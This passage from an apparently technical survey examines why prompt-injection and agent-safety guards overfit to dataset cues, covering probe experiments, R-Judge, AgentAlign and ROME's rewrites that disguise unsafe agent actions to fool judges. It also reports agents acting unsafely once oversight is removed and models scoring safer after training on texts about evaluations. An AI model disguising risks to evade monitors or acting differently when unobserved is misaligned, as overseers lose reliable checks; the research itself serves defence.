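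| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of that row's figures is probably slightly wrong. An earlier abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* gives only the 8.4-point gap, about half the size of the two largest. Cross-validation also ranks the probes misleadingly. The Llama probe scores lowest of the four in cross-validation but second highest on held-out datasets, well ahead of both Qwen probes.

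The true gap could be larger or smaller than the reported one. For Gemma and Qwen, Fomin chose the language model layer to read by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which probably makes their held-out scores slightly too high. But he also pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. A probability of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, and such differences can lower the pooled AUC even if each probe ranks the prompts in its own test set well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Pooling can't explain the whole gap, though, because BIPIA, a dataset of injections in emails, code and tables, had an AUC of only 0.655 by itself, with all of its scores coming from one probe.

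Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison for each dataset separately. The accuracies below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy, dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role play) | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
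| Enron (emails) | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The losses range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. These figures are approximate because the two accuracy columns are based on different samples of prompts and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts. Performance on a held-out dataset also depended on the language model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the smaller Qwen probe detected none.

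### What the name of a dataset reveals

Fomin's explanation starts with the fact that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. For instance, every Mosscap prompt includes the same system message, which contains a secret password. A probe trained on some of these prompts can recognize the rest by that message alone. When Mosscap is held out of training, the probe has to recognize the attempt to extract a password instead.

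Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% by chance, when given a transformed version of the model's activity, described below. Its accuracy was 89.1% when it used the same activity as the main Llama probe.

As with image datasets, an identifiable source matters only if it predicts the label, and here it predicts the label very well. A rule could ignore a prompt's text and score it only by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset. From the sizes and shares that Fomin reports, we calculate that this rule would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97, which is higher than that of any of the four probes on held-out datasets. An AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation is therefore weak evidence that a probe can recognize an attack.

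Recognizing which dataset a prompt came from can't explain all of the losses. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so a probe that only recognized the dataset would be about 50% accurate on it. The probe scored 94.5% on new prompts from Jayavibhav, and its score fell more when Jayavibhav was held out than it did for any other dataset in the table. It must have learned regularities within the dataset. These could be writing habits that go with one label, or they could reflect how Jayavibhav's makers defined "malicious", which may differ from other makers' definitions. Fomin calculated an average gap of 12.5 points over five datasets that contain both classes, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are malicious.

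The Enron result may have another cause. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data come from BIPIA and from LLMail, which contains only email attacks and no harmless examples. A probe could easily learn from these to associate emails with attacks. The probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron's emails when Enron was held out, compared with 0.8% when it was not.

### Features that depend on one dataset

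Fomin looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activity as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, about 47 of them active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role play, which would make a probe's weights easier to interpret.

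He then measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If w is the weight when the probe trains on all 18 datasets and w(−i) is the weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i

When Fomin held out the Jayavibhav dataset, the weight of one of Llama's features fell to 3% of its value in the full probe. A feature's retention is the smallest such ratio across all the held-out datasets, so this feature's retention would be 3% even if its weight stayed above 90% of its full-probe value whenever he held out one of the other 17. The feature was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply counting how often it was active on each would have made it look useful.

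Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) are for Gemma. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to safety. If only one dataset contained a kind of attack, a feature that correctly detected that attack would lose its weight when the dataset was held out. The weight could also move to a similar feature that detects the same thing.

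Deleting the 14 features barely changed the average AUC over the held-out datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose 2.8 points on Deepset and fell 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin suggests that other features supply the same information, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. They could still cause it, because the deletion removed only 14 of 131,072 features and many others may identify the same datasets.

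### Seven remedies

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on held-out datasets. The last result is for Gemma and the others are for Llama.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that guesses the dataset (DANN) | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions of activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
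| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so we can't subtract them from the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they are very small next to losses of 15 to 25 points on single datasets. Fomin describes his tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and he found no settings for DANN that both raised accuracy and gave stable results. In DomainBed, too, specialized methods did no better than ordinary training.

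Some of these remedies had little chance of working because the single-class datasets have no second class to balance against. DeGrave and colleagues expected DANN's approach to fail on the COVID-19 X-rays for a similar reason.

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the 16 that identify datasets must also help detect attacks. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and about safety partly overlaps in the model's activity, and that a successful remedy would have to separate the two.

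However, some overlap is unavoidable in this collection because AdvBench contains only harmful requests and Dolly only harmless ones. Even a direction that measured harmfulness perfectly would help tell the two datasets apart, so the overlap does not prove that the probe relies on anything it should ignore.

### Training on generated data and testing elsewhere

Other evidence suggests that what models learn from generated data does carry over to other datasets. Li and colleagues generated 2,000 more trajectories with the pipeline they had used to build ATBench, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on them to judge whether a trajectory is safe. They tested it on R-Judge, whose records come from other sources. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, and F1 from 82.0% to 87.3%. Both F1 scores are well above the 69% that a judge would get by calling every record unsafe.

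About 53% of R-Judge's records are unsafe. If F1 refers to the unsafe class, as it does for ATBench, the two measures together imply that the judge caught about 82% of unsafe records before training and 81% after, while its accuracy on safe records rose from about 80% to 95%. On that reading, training reduced false alarms but did not help the judge find more unsafe behavior.

That gain is useful, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Li and colleagues' claim that the judge learned safety patterns that hold for real agents. Both datasets include many records in which an agent meets a risk and handles it correctly, and both label these records safe. The judge may have learned mainly this labeling rule.

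#### How real R-Judge's records are

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes where the records that Li and colleagues call real came from. Of its 569 records, 414 (73%) come from InjecAgent, where researchers plant an attacker's instructions in tool outputs. Another 81 come from ToolEmu, where GPT-4 simulates the tools, and 24 from AgentMonitor, a project on supervising agents that use the open internet. The annotators made 55 themselves, some by replacing risky actions in ToolEmu records with safe ones and others by thinking of new cases and polishing them with ChatGPT. These parts add up to 574, so at least one count is wrong.

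People labeled all of the records, but most of the situations are artificial. The 24 records from AgentMonitor are probably the closest to ordinary use, but make up only 4% of the total. The experiment therefore shows transfer between sets of mostly artificial records.

R-Judge avoids the main fault of Fomin's collection, because a judge could not do well on R-Judge by recognizing a record's source. The scores Yuan and colleagues report imply that 200 of the 414 InjecAgent records and 100 of the other 155 are unsafe. A judge that used only whether a record came from InjecAgent would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 0.56.

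#### Other explanations for the gain

Li and colleagues also used a different generator, Qwen3-235B, while R-Judge's machine-written text comes at least partly from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. This difference rules out cues that only Qwen produces, but not the shared cues that Proebsting and Poliak found across language models.

A model may improve on R-Judge without training on agent records. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to recognize harmful content in conversations, had an F1 of 71.8%, compared with 55.8% for a chat model built on the same base. But the original Llama Guard, built on an older base model, labeled almost every record safe and scored below 1%. To show that the ATBench pipeline teaches something specific to agents, Li and colleagues would have needed to compare their judge with one trained on other safety data.

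A high R-Judge score is also weak evidence of performance on harder cases. The 4-billion-parameter guard from the AgentDoG project, also trained on trajectories, scores 91.8% on R-Judge but only 64.0% on ATBench.

#### Agents that learn to refuse

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, had language models write harmful and harmless requests around the same 240 sequences of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file and posting the result. They trained three small models to refuse the harmful requests and carry out the others, then tested them on AgentHarm, whose 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts were written by people in another group. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 79.5% for Ministral-8B, from 21.6% to 85.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 52.8% to 88.6% for Functionary-Small. Refusals of harmless tasks rose only to 2.8%, 5.7% and 12.5%, so the models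 did not simply learn to refuse everything. Style probably doesn't explain most of this gain, since language models wrote the training requests and people wrote the test requests. However, AgentHarm's harmful requests are openly malicious, so the result doesn't show that the agents would resist a prompt injection or notice a harmful side effect of an innocent request. Zhang and colleagues also chose the ratio of harmful to harmless training examples through pilot experiments, and if those used AgentHarm, the scores would be slightly too high.

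### Why transfer doesn't rule out an inflated score

These results don't contradict Fomin's, because the comparisons are different. He compared the same kind of probe on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, whereas Li and Zhang and their colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones on unfamiliar data. Training can help on new data even when the score on familiar data greatly overstates how much it helps.

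Fomin's Llama probe, for example, had an AUC of 0.912 on held-out datasets, retaining 83% of the advantage over chance that it had in cross-validation. Fomin also compared it with Llama Guard 3, setting the probe's threshold so that both flagged 3% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 60% of the injections hidden in emails and other outside text, while Llama Guard caught 27%. On direct requests for harmful content, which Llama Guard was built to detect, the probe caught 64% and Llama Guard caught 97%.

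The ATBench judge might also lose a lot of accuracy when it moves to R-Judge, but we can't tell how much. Li and colleagues tested how well it identifies the source and type of risk in ATBench's unsafe trajectories, but they don't report how often it distinguishes safe from unsafe trajectories there.

Of the three studies, AgentAlign has the cleanest separation between training and test data, since people wrote the test requests. Some of Fomin's held-out datasets closely resemble datasets in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the Llama probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when he held out one at a time but only 44.6% when he held out both. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset. Holding out one dataset leaves the copies in the others, so the scores on harmless prompts are probably a little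 too high.

### What a held-out dataset still misses

Holding out a dataset, like holding out one of AgentDojo's environments, can't expose a cue that appears in all of the data. It also doesn't cover attackers who study a guard and adapt to it, as Fomin points out. There are also still few datasets. With 16 for training, the term in the limit on average risk in new domains is 1.02, so the limit again guarantees nothing.

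For agents, the most serious omission from Fomin's collection is ordinary tool use. InjecAgent is the only dataset he describes as including tool definitions, and all of its prompts are attacks. The Llama probe flags 98.9% of them, but it may be detecting the injected instructions or flagging any text that contains tool calls. The probe's false-alarm rate of 6.8% doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it was measured on emails and chatbot requests. To find out, researchers would need to run the probe on records of agents using the same tools for harmless tasks.

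## Removing cues from a dataset, and what remains

Researchers who find cues in a dataset can delete examples, reweight them, or write new ones. All these methods have weakened known cues in language data. But they haven't reliably made models more accurate on data from other sources, and some repairs create new cues.

### Deleting examples

The word "no" is a strong cue for contradiction in natural language inference data. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the contradictions that contain it, an obvious repair, creates a new cue. The invented counts below, for 1,000 hypotheses containing "no", show why.

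| | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Accuracy of the best guess from "no" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 800 | 120 | 80 | 80% |
| Contradictions with "no" deleted | 0 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Labels balanced | 80 | 80 | 80 | 33% |

After the deletion, a model can use "no" to rule out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across labels instead, but here that means discarding 760 of the 1,000 examples. They also point out that easy examples can teach valid inferences. "Animal" is a cue for entailment, but inferring "animal" from "dog" is also correct, and a model trained without such examples may not learn to do it.

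In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid both problems by targeting phrases instead of single words. They looked for phrases of up to three words, such as "There are no", that occur with one label in more than a chosen share of cases. They then removed training examples containing these phrases and retrained several models. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, ESIM, on SNLI. In the "easy" test examples, every such phrase points to the correct label, and in the "hard" ones, every such phrase points to a wrong label.

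| Training data | Share of SNLI kept | All (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Phrases above 80% removed | 67.4% | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| Random sample of the same size | 67.4% | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| Phrases above 50% removed | 4.0% | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Random sample of the same size | 4.0% | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

Light deletion raised accuracy on the hard examples by 2.7 points, even with a third less data. Heavy deletion left so little data that the model did worse on everything. Liu and colleagues don't report how well a hypothesis-only classifier does on the reduced training sets, so we can't tell whether the deletion created new cues.

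### Filtering with a model

Deletion by phrase can only remove cues that someone has thought to look for. Adversarial filtering removes examples that a model can easily predict. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) used a version called AFLite to build WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Each question asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs called twins, in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, if Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "he had less time to get ready for school" refers to Robert, and "he had more time" refers to Samuel.

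After other workers had checked the questions, about 53,000 remained. AFLite then worked as follows.

1. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, which they then discarded. They used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 64 random selections.
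3. Each question's score was the share of these predictions that were correct, counting only classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 qualified for removal.

After the removals, 12,282 questions remained. The removed questions included a pair about a monkey that "loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks" because he found them exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can work out what "them" refers to by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. No single word gives away the answer, so counting words would probably miss this cue.

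RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. When it saw only the words near the blank, it scored 50.0%, which is chance. But it reached 79.1% only when its training included the questions that filtering had removed. It stayed at chance when trained on just the 9,248 filtered training questions, although 10,234 questions from the unfiltered training set were enough for 74.7%. These results don't show whether the removed questions teach the task in an easier form or teach cues that are still present in the test.

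Filtering also removed one question from some of the twin pairs. In a complete pair, every word the twins share appears once with each answer, so it can't predict which answer is correct. About a third of the questions left after filtering had lost their twin, and so lacked this protection.

#### How the filtering model shapes the test

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI with embeddings from three models. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original and filtered data.

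| | Original | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa scored 30 points lower under the strictest filter, but only 4.3 points lower when trained on a random sample of the same size. The hypothesis-only score was still well above the one in three expected by chance, so some cues probably remained. Human scores also fell by 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

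Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a filtered test depends on the weaknesses of the model used to filter it. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 examples wrong, with ten errors in common. If the test keeps only A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%. If it keeps only B's errors, the scores are reversed. The models are equally accurate on the full set, so a developer could top the ranking with a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. Bowman and Dahl add that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model already has them.

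AFLite is less extreme than this example, since it removes only examples that simple classifiers predict consistently. RoBERTa beat BERT on all four versions of SNLI, so filtering did not change their ranking. But RoBERTa's lead was 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT and 5.6 on the data filtered with RoBERTa, compared with 1.3 on the original. The choice of filter therefore affects the size of the differences, as Bowman and Dahl would expect.

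Filtered data can still be useful for training. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about a third of SNLI, selected by a milder filter, and tested it on the HANS examples where shortcuts give the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on the subsequence examples and from 88.4% to 94.1% on the lexical overlap examples. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, a network trained on filtered ImageNet data scored 10.4%, better than the 8.5% from a random sample of the same size but worse than the 20.6% from the full training set.

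### Reweighting and adversarial training

Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes those that contradict a cue count for more. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each training example the weight

w = 1 / P(y | h)

where P(y | h) is the probability of its label y given only its hypothesis h. They estimated this probability with a hypothesis-only BERT classifier that had not trained on the example.

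Suppose that, of 100 hypotheses containing "sleeping", 84 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 6 are entailments, and that a classifier estimates the probabilities from this word alone. The weights are then 1/0.84, 1/0.10 and 1/0.06, so each label has a total weight of 100 and the word no longer favors any of them. But an example whose label had an estimated probability of 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000, even if the label were simply wrong. To limit such weights, Zhang and colleagues used

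w = 1 / ( (1 − ε) × P(y | h) + ε )

With ε = 0.01, that example's weight falls to about 91. A larger ε makes the weights more equal and leaves more of the cue in place.

They trained DIIN with these weights on SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested it on both and on SICK and JOCI, whose makers did not have workers write hypotheses to fit a label. The table shows accuracy with ε set to 0.01 for SNLI and 0.02 for MultiNLI, the values at which hypothesis-only models did about as well as chance.

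| Test set | Trained on SNLI (%) | SNLI, reweighted (%) | Trained on MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI, reweighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.0 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 61.4 |
| MultiNLI | 62.0 | 54.5 | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| SICK | 52.1 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| JOCI | 45.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 48.6 |

Reweighting lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points on SNLI and MultiNLI, even when the model was trained on one and tested on the other. The two datasets share many cues, so a model that uses those cues has an advantage on both. The only large gain was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, whose cues tend to point to the wrong label on JOCI. The gains on SICK were small, and all four scores there were close to or below 56.9%, the accuracy of always giving the most common label in Poliak and colleagues' test.

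The model did better on SICK and JOCI with mild reweighting (ε = 0.1) than with any stronger setting, even though hypothesis-only models could still predict many of the labels at ε = 0.1. Removing more of the cue didn't improve transfer. This may be partly because extreme weights make a model learn mostly from a few odd or mislabeled examples.

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the data. Liu and colleagues used a method like DANN, but their second network predicts the label rather than the domain from the main model's encoding of the hypothesis. In its simplest form, the method raised accuracy on the hard SNLI examples only from 58.9% to 59.9%. When they also used their list of phrases to give some examples more weight, accuracy on hard examples reached 67.3%, and the gap between easy and hard examples shrank from 38.3 points to 10.9.

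However, 19 of those 27.4 points came from lower accuracy on the easy examples, and accuracy on the whole test fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. The same kind of phrase list also defined which test examples were hard, so the result is weak evidence about cues missing from the list. Liu and colleagues didn't test the models on another dataset.

### Writing counterfactual pairs

Another repair is to add examples that break the link between cue and label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) did this by revising 1,670 SNLI examples. Each revision changed either the premise or the hypothesis so that a different label became correct. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so the hypothesis alone can't predict the label. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on the original and revised examples together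 lowered its accuracy from 69% to 44%.

They also compared models that saw both sentences. A model trained on 8,300 original and revised examples scored 67.1% on revised test examples and 73.5% on ordinary ones. A model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples scored 55.4% on the revised test and 77.8% on the ordinary one. Training on 500,000 ordinary examples raised those scores to 64.3% and 90.4%, so far more ordinary data improved performance on the revised test nearly as much as the revisions did.

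The revised training and test examples came from the same editing process, so these gains don't show that a model would do better on data from elsewhere. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce overly simple changes, so they had a language model rewrite reviews more freely to change their sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and new domains, and in some settings worked better than training on edits by people. But a freer rewrite changes more of the text, which makes it harder to know what the model learned from the difference.

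### What generation makes possible

Researchers who generate their own data can produce the examples needed to break the link between a cue and a label, which often can't be collected. For example, every unsafe AgentDojo step has the "INFORMATION" tags in its history, so deleting steps could balance the tags only by removing every untagged step. Neither reweighting nor filtering can supply the missing untagged unsafe steps. Researchers could instead run the same attacks with different tags or none, and add the resulting steps to the dataset.

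Dataset builders could also generate safe and unsafe versions of the same trajectory, as the ATBench pipeline does. They would then need to check only the parts that differ for cues, as long as the dataset keeps both versions. If a later filter removes one, the text the two versions shared can again become a cue.

*RePolicy* (2026), a project on guards that apply written safety policies, generates safe and unsafe trajectories under different task and environment configurations. If some configurations mostly produce one label, a guard could learn to recognize the configuration. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates, and this could discard one trajectory from a closely matched pair.

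#### ROME's rewritten trajectories

Rewriting can also make unsafe behavior harder to spot. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, built a pipeline called ROME that takes 100 unsafe records from R-Judge and has a language model rewrite each one in three ways:

- "Implicit risks" describes the harmful action in technical or harmless-sounding language.
- "Contextual ambiguity" adds a plausible but incomplete justification.
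- "Shortcut decision-making" adds urgency, an appeal to authority or similar pressure.

Each time, the model receives three or four handwritten examples of the relevant disguise. In one case, an agent asked to save energy during a trip turns off the front door security camera. In the rewritten version, the agent follows a "standard energy conservation protocol" and puts the camera into sleep mode.

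The second and third rewrites are not paired edits of a single cue, although they are defined as changing the prompt and leaving the agent's actions alone. Zhang and Zhu's audit shows that the rewrites changed more than four turns on average, and that at least 98 of the 100 records of each type had changes to both the user's and the agent's messages.

An automated reviewer discards rewrites that have lost the original unsafe intent. A panel of three language models then votes on whether each remaining rewrite is challenging, fits its category and is plausible. Three graduate students who applied the same criteria to all 300 rewrites largely agreed with the panel (Cohen's κ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). None of the three criteria covers whether the rewrite is still unsafe, so the unsafe label depends mainly on the automated reviewer, which Zhang and Zhu call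 a preliminary check.

In one of Zhang and Zhu's examples, a user originally asks how to jailbreak an iPhone. In the rewrite, a cybersecurity student needs administrator access to an old, isolated test phone for a supervised project. Zhang and Zhu treat the student's explanation as a disguise, but a reasonable reader could decide that the request has become safe. If it has, the benchmark counts a judge's correct answer of "safe" as an error.

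Each test used 100 unsafe records and the same 100 safe ones. The table gives F1 in percent for judges that received no examples or extra training.

| Judge | Original | Implicit risks | Contextual ambiguity | Shortcut decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 27.0 | 47.6 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.2 | 57.7 | 80.2 | 62.8 |
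| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.9 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 43.4 |
| *Always "unsafe"* | *66.7* | *66.7* | *66.7* | *66.7* |

Only the implicit-risk rewrites lowered every judge's score. The other two kinds of rewrite had mixed effects, and the paper's detailed results give Qwen3-235B 46.3 instead of 57.1 for contextual ambiguity. Four of the six judges scored below the constant answer even on the original records, so their scores are a poor baseline. DeepSeek-R1's results are clearer evidence. It judged 91% of the safe records correctly, and its scores imply that the share of unsafe records it detected fell from about 73% to 44% when technical language disguised the risk. R1 may have relied on explicit wording in the originals, but the rewrites may also be harder to judge or, in some cases, no longer unsafe.

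Newer models detected more of the implicit risks, from 71% for GPT-5 to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Zhang and Zhu ran these models only on unsafe records, where a judge that always answers "unsafe" would detect 100%. The judges ranked in nearly the same order whichever of three language models did the rewriting, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. This suggests that the rankings don't come from patterns in one model's rewritten text, though they could still come from patterns common to all three.

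The design also creates a new cue. In each of the three challenge sets, a language model rewrote all the unsafe records and none of the safe ones, so any trace of the rewriting predicts the label, as the hospital did in the COVID-19 data. The judges in the table were not trained on these records, so they could not have learned the cue from them, but a guard trained on the records could. Zhang and Zhu list ambiguous but safe cases as a next step. Rewriting the safe records in the same three ways would supply such cases and make the cue less useful.

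#### Matched pairs in newer safety data

*EMBGuard* (2026) comes closer to matched pairs for agents that act in a physical setting. It creates a safer version of a trajectory by finding the step where the planned action would be dangerous, inserting steps that remove the hazard, and then continuing with the original actions. The safer version is therefore always longer, so a guard that saw whole trajectories could use length as a cue. The paper's own guard judges one proposed action at a time from an image, so it does not see the total length, but it may still be able to recognize the inserted actions.

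*SafetyPairs* (2025) edits images so that a safe and an unsafe version differ in the features relevant to safety. It reports that the editing models make mistakes, so it uses another model to answer questions about each edited image and regenerates the images that fail. When an agent record is edited, its label needs a similar check.

We know of no partial-input baseline for a dataset of matched agent trajectories. One version would give a classifier only the agent's replies, without the request or the tool outputs, and test whether it can tell the safe version from the unsafe one. Another would train a classifier to distinguish rewritten records from originals, as has been done with the revised SNLI examples. Both tests should keep the two versions of each trajectory on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a model that has memorized one version's label may give the same answer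 for the other and score below chance, which would hide any cue the rewriting left.

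## Where agents differ from the earlier classifiers

The inference models and image classifiers in the earlier sections learned from a training set and then labeled fixed examples. A guard trained on generated trajectories does much the same, so the lessons apply to it fairly directly. An agent that acts differs from these classifiers in five ways, which determine how far the analogy holds.

### Agents that never saw the training set

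FastText could use "nobody" as a cue for contradiction because it was trained on SNLI examples. Researchers usually run general-purpose agents on AgentDojo or AgentHarm without training them on either benchmark. A partial-input baseline shows what a model could learn by training on a benchmark's labels, so a high baseline score is weaker evidence against these agents' results than it was against the inference models' results.

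This protection disappears when developers train an agent on similar generated data. AgentAlign's models, for example, learned refusal from requests that language models had written. If harmful and harmless requests differ in style, an agent can learn to refuse requests because of their style. This can affect benchmark results even if a different model wrote the benchmark, since Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers kept roughly two thirds of their gain on another model's text. Developers could check for this problem by running the same paired edits before and after safety training. An effect that appears only afterwards probably comes from the training.

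Training on text about tests may be enough to change a model's score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were in a test. Part of the gain could be real, if the documents also taught the models what counts as safe behavior. But the result means that keeping a benchmark's examples out of the training data doesn't guarantee an unaffected score.

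### Actions that change the next input

A guard reads a finished record, whereas an agent produces the record as it goes. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen by step t, a_t its action and o_t+1 the tool's output. The probability of a trajectory, given the starting scenario, is

P(trajectory) = Π_t [ π(a_t | h_t) × P(o_t+1 | h_t, a_t) ]

Here π is the agent's probability of choosing each action, and the other factor describes how the environment responds. A different first action leads to different later inputs. Most of the input doesn't exist until the agent acts, so a researcher can't delete the user's request from it the way one can delete a premise from a classifier's input. A researcher can delete the request from a stored history and ask for the next action, but this tests a single step in a situation that the agent might never have reached.

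Small effects can also accumulate across steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of an unsafe action at each of ten independent steps, 9.6% of its runs will contain at least one. If a cue raises the chance to 2% per step, the share of unsafe runs rises to 18.3%, but a test of single steps would find a difference of only one percentage point. Effects can also shrink if the agent checks its work and corrects an early mistake.

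Withholding information can even make an agent look safer. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests phone-use agents at moments when the next action decides whether the interaction stays safe. It counts safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful. These failures became more common when the researchers removed the visual input, and a score based only on harm would count them as safe. Starting at these moments fixes the input, as in the classifier tests, but doesn't test whether the agent would have reached them by itself.

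Researchers can instead change the scenario and run the agent again, as *AURA-Eval* (2026) did with several kinds of change. Of 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 (52%) became unsafe when the researchers removed oversight. When they changed the scale of the risk, 14 of 78 (18%) became unsafe. Some of these cases would probably have become unsafe on a second run of the same scenario, because the comparison starts only from safe cases and agents don't always act the same way twice. Rerunning the unchanged scenarios would show how many, as the placebo did in the paired edits on guards. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 52%, because the rate was much lower when only the scale changed.

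An agent can also neglect information it has received. *SEAM* (2026) gives computer-use agents tasks in which a fact about a person makes an otherwise ordinary action harmful. At the point of confirming the action, the agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

An agent's behavior can still depend on a shortcut, as a classifier's predictions can, but this difference means that finding the shortcut requires running the agent repeatedly in edited environments.

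### Cues that a safe agent should use

A pasture in the background can help a classifier guess that an image shows a cow, but the correct label is the same if the cow is on a beach. For an agent, the correct response to an instruction depends on its origin, so the origin is part of the construct. If a bank's customer asks an agent to pay a landlord, the payment is legitimate, but if the same request comes from an attacker's text file, the payment is theft.

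Deployed systems may mark untrusted content, so a guard can reasonably consider marks such as AgentDojo's "INFORMATION" tags, even though their exact wording is accidental.

A legitimate cue can still mislead if a model learns its weight from the benchmark. By Bayes' rule,

odds of unsafe, given the tag = odds of unsafe × P(tag | unsafe) / P(tag | safe)

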